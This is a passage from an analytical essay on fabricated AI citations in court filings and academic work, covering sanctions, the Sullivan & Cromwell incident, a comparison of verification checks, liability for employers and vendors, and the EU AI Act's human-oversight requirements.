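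The criminologist Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found that the likelihood of getting caught deters crime much more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Some rough arithmetic suggests why that could matter here. Suppose that skipping the reading saves a lawyer five hours, worth $2,000 at $400 an hour, and leads to a $3,000 penalty one time in 20. The expected penalty is $150. For it to match the $2,000 saved, judges would have to raise the fine to $40,000 or catch two thirds of offenders.

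Lawyers also fear for their licences and reputations, so the deterrent is stronger than fines alone. But many of the lawyers in the early cases did not know that a chatbot could invent a case, so the threat of a penalty could not have deterred them. Oliver Roberts has proposed that courts report every AI-related sanction to the Administrative Office of the US Courts, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). That would give researchers better data on penalties, although it would still leave out errors that nobody caught.

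### Sullivan & Cromwell's policy

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion for Prince Global Holdings in the New York bankruptcy court that contained invented and misquoted authorities. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* that Andrew Dietderich, a partner, apologised nine days later in a letter to Chief Judge Martin Glenn. The firm learned of the errors from opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*.

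Dietderich wrote that the firm had "comprehensive policies and training requirements" on AI. But it had not followed its own protocols or properly reviewed the citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). The firm's standard review before filing also failed to detect the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*.

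Sullivan & Cromwell's policy did not stop the motion from reaching the court when people had not followed it. This was more dangerous because the motion asked for relief *ex parte*, meaning before the other side had a chance to respond. The judge could have acted on false authorities before anyone with a reason to check them had read the motion. People are also most likely to skip a routine in an emergency, although it is not clear that haste caused this failure.

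The firm handled the aftermath well. It attached a list of the errors to the letter, reviewed its other filings in the case, and found no further errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). If the firm had checked its citations against their sources ten days earlier, it would not have needed to send the letter.

Butler Snow, another large firm, had the same problem as Sullivan & Cromwell. It already had AI policies and an AI committee when its lawyers filed fake citations in an Alabama prison case in 2025. Judge Anna Manasco removed three of the lawyers from the case but did not punish the firm, partly because it had tried to prevent the misconduct. The policies therefore helped the firm avoid a penalty, but they did not keep the fake citations out of court. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach* argues that the lawyers'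 penalties went too far, because the motions had stated the law correctly and the opponent suffered no real harm.

Medicine has better evidence on the difference between adopting a procedure and following it. A 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world found that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when teams worked through a safety checklist. After Ontario made hospitals adopt checklists, a 2014 study of 101 hospitals found no significant fall in deaths. Hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but critics suspected that many teams had ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

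### Checks that do not depend on memory or goodwill

Some courts have begun to require checks as part of their sanctions. In January 2026 a federal judge in Georgia ordered a lawyer to attach to every later filing a sworn statement that he had personally checked each citation and quotation. A false statement would be a clear offence, but the lawyer could still sign without checking. Other checks leave evidence that somebody did them, or don't need the drafter's cooperation. The time estimates below are rough, and assume that it takes two minutes to find a case and 20 to read it.

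| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost for a brief citing 30 cases | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing a copy of every authority | Invented cases | Misstatements, unless someone reads the copies | One hour with a legal database, much more without | No trial |
| Automated look-up | Invented cases and wrong references | Real cases cited for the wrong point | Minutes, plus time spent on false alarms | Large tests |
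| Second reader who did not draft | All types, if the reader opens the sources | Omissions the reader doesn't know about | Up to ten hours | Mixed, mostly from medicine |
| Random audit of 5% of filings | All types, in the filings selected | Everything in the other 95% | Half an hour on average | Good in other fields |
| Time set aside for checking | Nothing by itself | Whatever the lawyer does not check | The hours of reading | Little |

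In *Thornton v. Flathead County*, on 23 January 2026, a federal court in Montana ordered a self-represented man who had cited three invented cases to file a hard copy of the source for every authority he cited. Like the printing rule that Judge Wingate adopted for his staff, the order guards against invented cases almost completely. It also lets the judge check doubtful quotations against the real text. The copies need to come from a recognised source, because the lawyers in *Mata* answered a request for copies with opinions that ChatGPT had written.

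The cost falls hardest on people like Thornton, who may have to pay to access and print each case. Lawyer Ex Machina also describes a cheaper proposal by Shay Elbaum, which would require copies only of unpublished cases. It would have covered the fake case in *Mercante*, which had a Westlaw number, but not *Varghese*, the most famous fake in *Mata*, because ChatGPT gave it a reference to the official printed reports.

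Requiring lawyers to produce copies of the cases they cite prevents errors only if the copies are due with the filing. English courts often require a bundle of the cited cases before a hearing, but the barrister in *Ayinde* cited fake cases earlier, in the document that set out the claim.

Automated look-up is the check that takes the least effort, and the largest tests of it come from science. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) describes a study in which software compared 21.6 million references in physics, chemistry, engineering and related fields with publication databases and flagged 1,135 as suspicious. Two experts examined 400 of the flagged references and agreed that 85.8% were fictitious. About one flag in seven was wrong, which adds little work for an editor but is a good reason not to reject papers automatically.

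Journals could use help catching invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers on four large repositories contained 146,932 of them in 2025, of which moderators and journals caught only a fraction. A court could also search for each citation when a lawyer uploads a brief, and ask the lawyer to explain any it can't match.

Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a real case cited for the wrong point passes a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's tool for checking whether a case is still good law. The Ninth Circuit made the same objection when it suspended two immigration lawyers in June. In a passage quoted by Steptoe, the court wrote that a competent lawyer who has checked that the citations are real "must also read and reason".

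A second reader can catch misstatements too. According to Garner, Judge Guido Calabresi of the Second Circuit has his clerks check the citations in every brief and read it for reliability before reading it for substance. That order seems wise, because a persuasive argument makes people less inclined to doubt the cases it cites. However, Sullivan & Cromwell's review was also supposed to catch errors before filing. A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues (2020) found too little evidence to say whether having a second nurse check medication reduces mistakes. Drafters and second readers may each check less carefully if they know the other is also checking.

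A firm can reduce this problem by giving the second reader a list of the citations and asking for the passage that supports each one, which the reader can't find without opening the sources. But many lawyers have no colleague to ask. Stanford CIS (2025) examined 114 US cases in which lawyers were accused of citing hallucinated material, and most of those lawyers worked alone or in small firms. For them, copies and automated look-up are more realistic.

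Opposing lawyers provide a second check on a filing at no cost to the drafter, and courts have started to expect more of them. In September 2025, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award fees to the other side, partly because its lawyers had not reported the fabrications, according to the ABA Journal. Refusing fees gives opposing lawyers a reason to check citations, but it also makes their clients pay for the other side's carelessness.

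Random audits work mainly by changing what people expect. If a firm picks 5% of its filings at random and checks every citation in them, a lawyer who makes 20 careless filings a year has a 64% chance that at least one is audited ($1-0.95^{20}$). The best evidence is from outside law. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken found that raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% reduced the share of spending that Indonesian village road projects lost to theft and waste by about eight percentage points. Lawyers who make honest mistakes may respond less than officials tempted to steal, but audits would still find some of their mistakes.

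These checks only work if people have time to do them. A law firm can schedule the reading before the filing deadline, and the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 lets lawyers who bill by the hour charge for time spent reviewing AI output. Editors and universities can similarly set the number of articles or essays per person according to how long a proper check takes. This uses up much of the time AI was supposed to save.

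The best combination of checks for a legal brief is probably to run an automated look-up of the citations early, attach copies of the cited sources to the filing, and have someone other than the drafter match each claim to a passage in them. Marking has no source to attach, so the nearest equivalent is software that hides the AI's mark until the lecturer has submitted their own.

### Employers, supervisors and vendors

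Penalties may fall on the wrong person, a worry that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that people who work with automated systems can absorb the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the system and its makers even when the person blamed had little control over what happened. Her examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left them to take over in confusion.

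The usual reply is that personal liability keeps the duty clear. If a lawyer could blame the firm, and the firm the software company, each would have a reason to leave the checking to somebody else. The lawyer is also in a much better position than Elish's pilots, who had minutes to understand a failing aircraft. Steven Feldman had days to open 60 cases and did not have to understand the software.

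That reply is convincing for most lawyers' filings, but much less so for a junior who must approve an AI rewrite every nine minutes. The fairness of the blame depends on whether the person had the time, the access to sources and the authority to stop the work. If they did not, whoever set the workload should be held responsible for the result, either along with the person who signed or instead of them.

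The law already allows some of this. Rule 11 usually makes firms responsible along with the signer, and the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on the immigration lawyers' firm, according to Vaquill. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that the law should treat AI agents as agents of the organisation that deploys them, since a company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal similarly held the airline responsible for wrong advice about fares that its website's chatbot gave a passenger.

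Companies that sell tools to professionals rarely answer for errors in the output. Their contracts usually leave the checking to the customer, although their advertising has sometimes suggested that little was needed. Magesh and Surani found that legal research companies claimed their products largely prevented hallucinations without publishing evidence, and often without defining the term. Charlotin, who has since tracked how such claims changed, thinks most of the vendors overclaimed and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

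A lawyer who relied on such a claim still had to read the cases. But it seems wrong for the vendor to bear none of the cost if it sold the product as a way to avoid that work. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they will not help much because they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a fine or a lost lawsuit. Buyers could protect themselves better by asking for a contract that states a measured error rate and provides a refund if the tool does worse.

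### What the EU AI Act requires of institutions

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required organisations that supply or use AI, and individuals who use it professionally, to take measures to give their staff sufficient AI literacy. This means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and understand its risks. The requirement began to apply in February 2025. Literacy helps prevent errors that come from ignorance, such as trusting a chatbot to confirm its own citations, but it does less to stop people who know the risk and skip the check, as Sullivan & Cromwell's training showed.

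The Act's stricter rules cover the "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III. In education, these include deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned and detecting forbidden behaviour during tests. Marking software is therefore covered, but a detector used on take-home essays arguably is not. In justice, the list covers systems meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It does not include lawyers' own research tools or journalism. Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task or improve something a person has already finished.

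Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias. Article 26 covers the organisations that use the systems, such as universities and courts. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

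Article 26 is the part of the Act that comes closest to addressing Elish's argument, because a university that gives a lecturer two minutes to approve each AI mark would struggle to show that it had supported the lecturer's oversight. The records could also help a student prove what happened. But the EU's 2026 amendments postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

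Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its supplier intends it for, and OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as marking software. But under Article 25, an organisation that changes a general system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. A university that told its lecturers to mark with a chatbot could therefore have to meet design and testing requirements for a model it did not build and cannot inspect.
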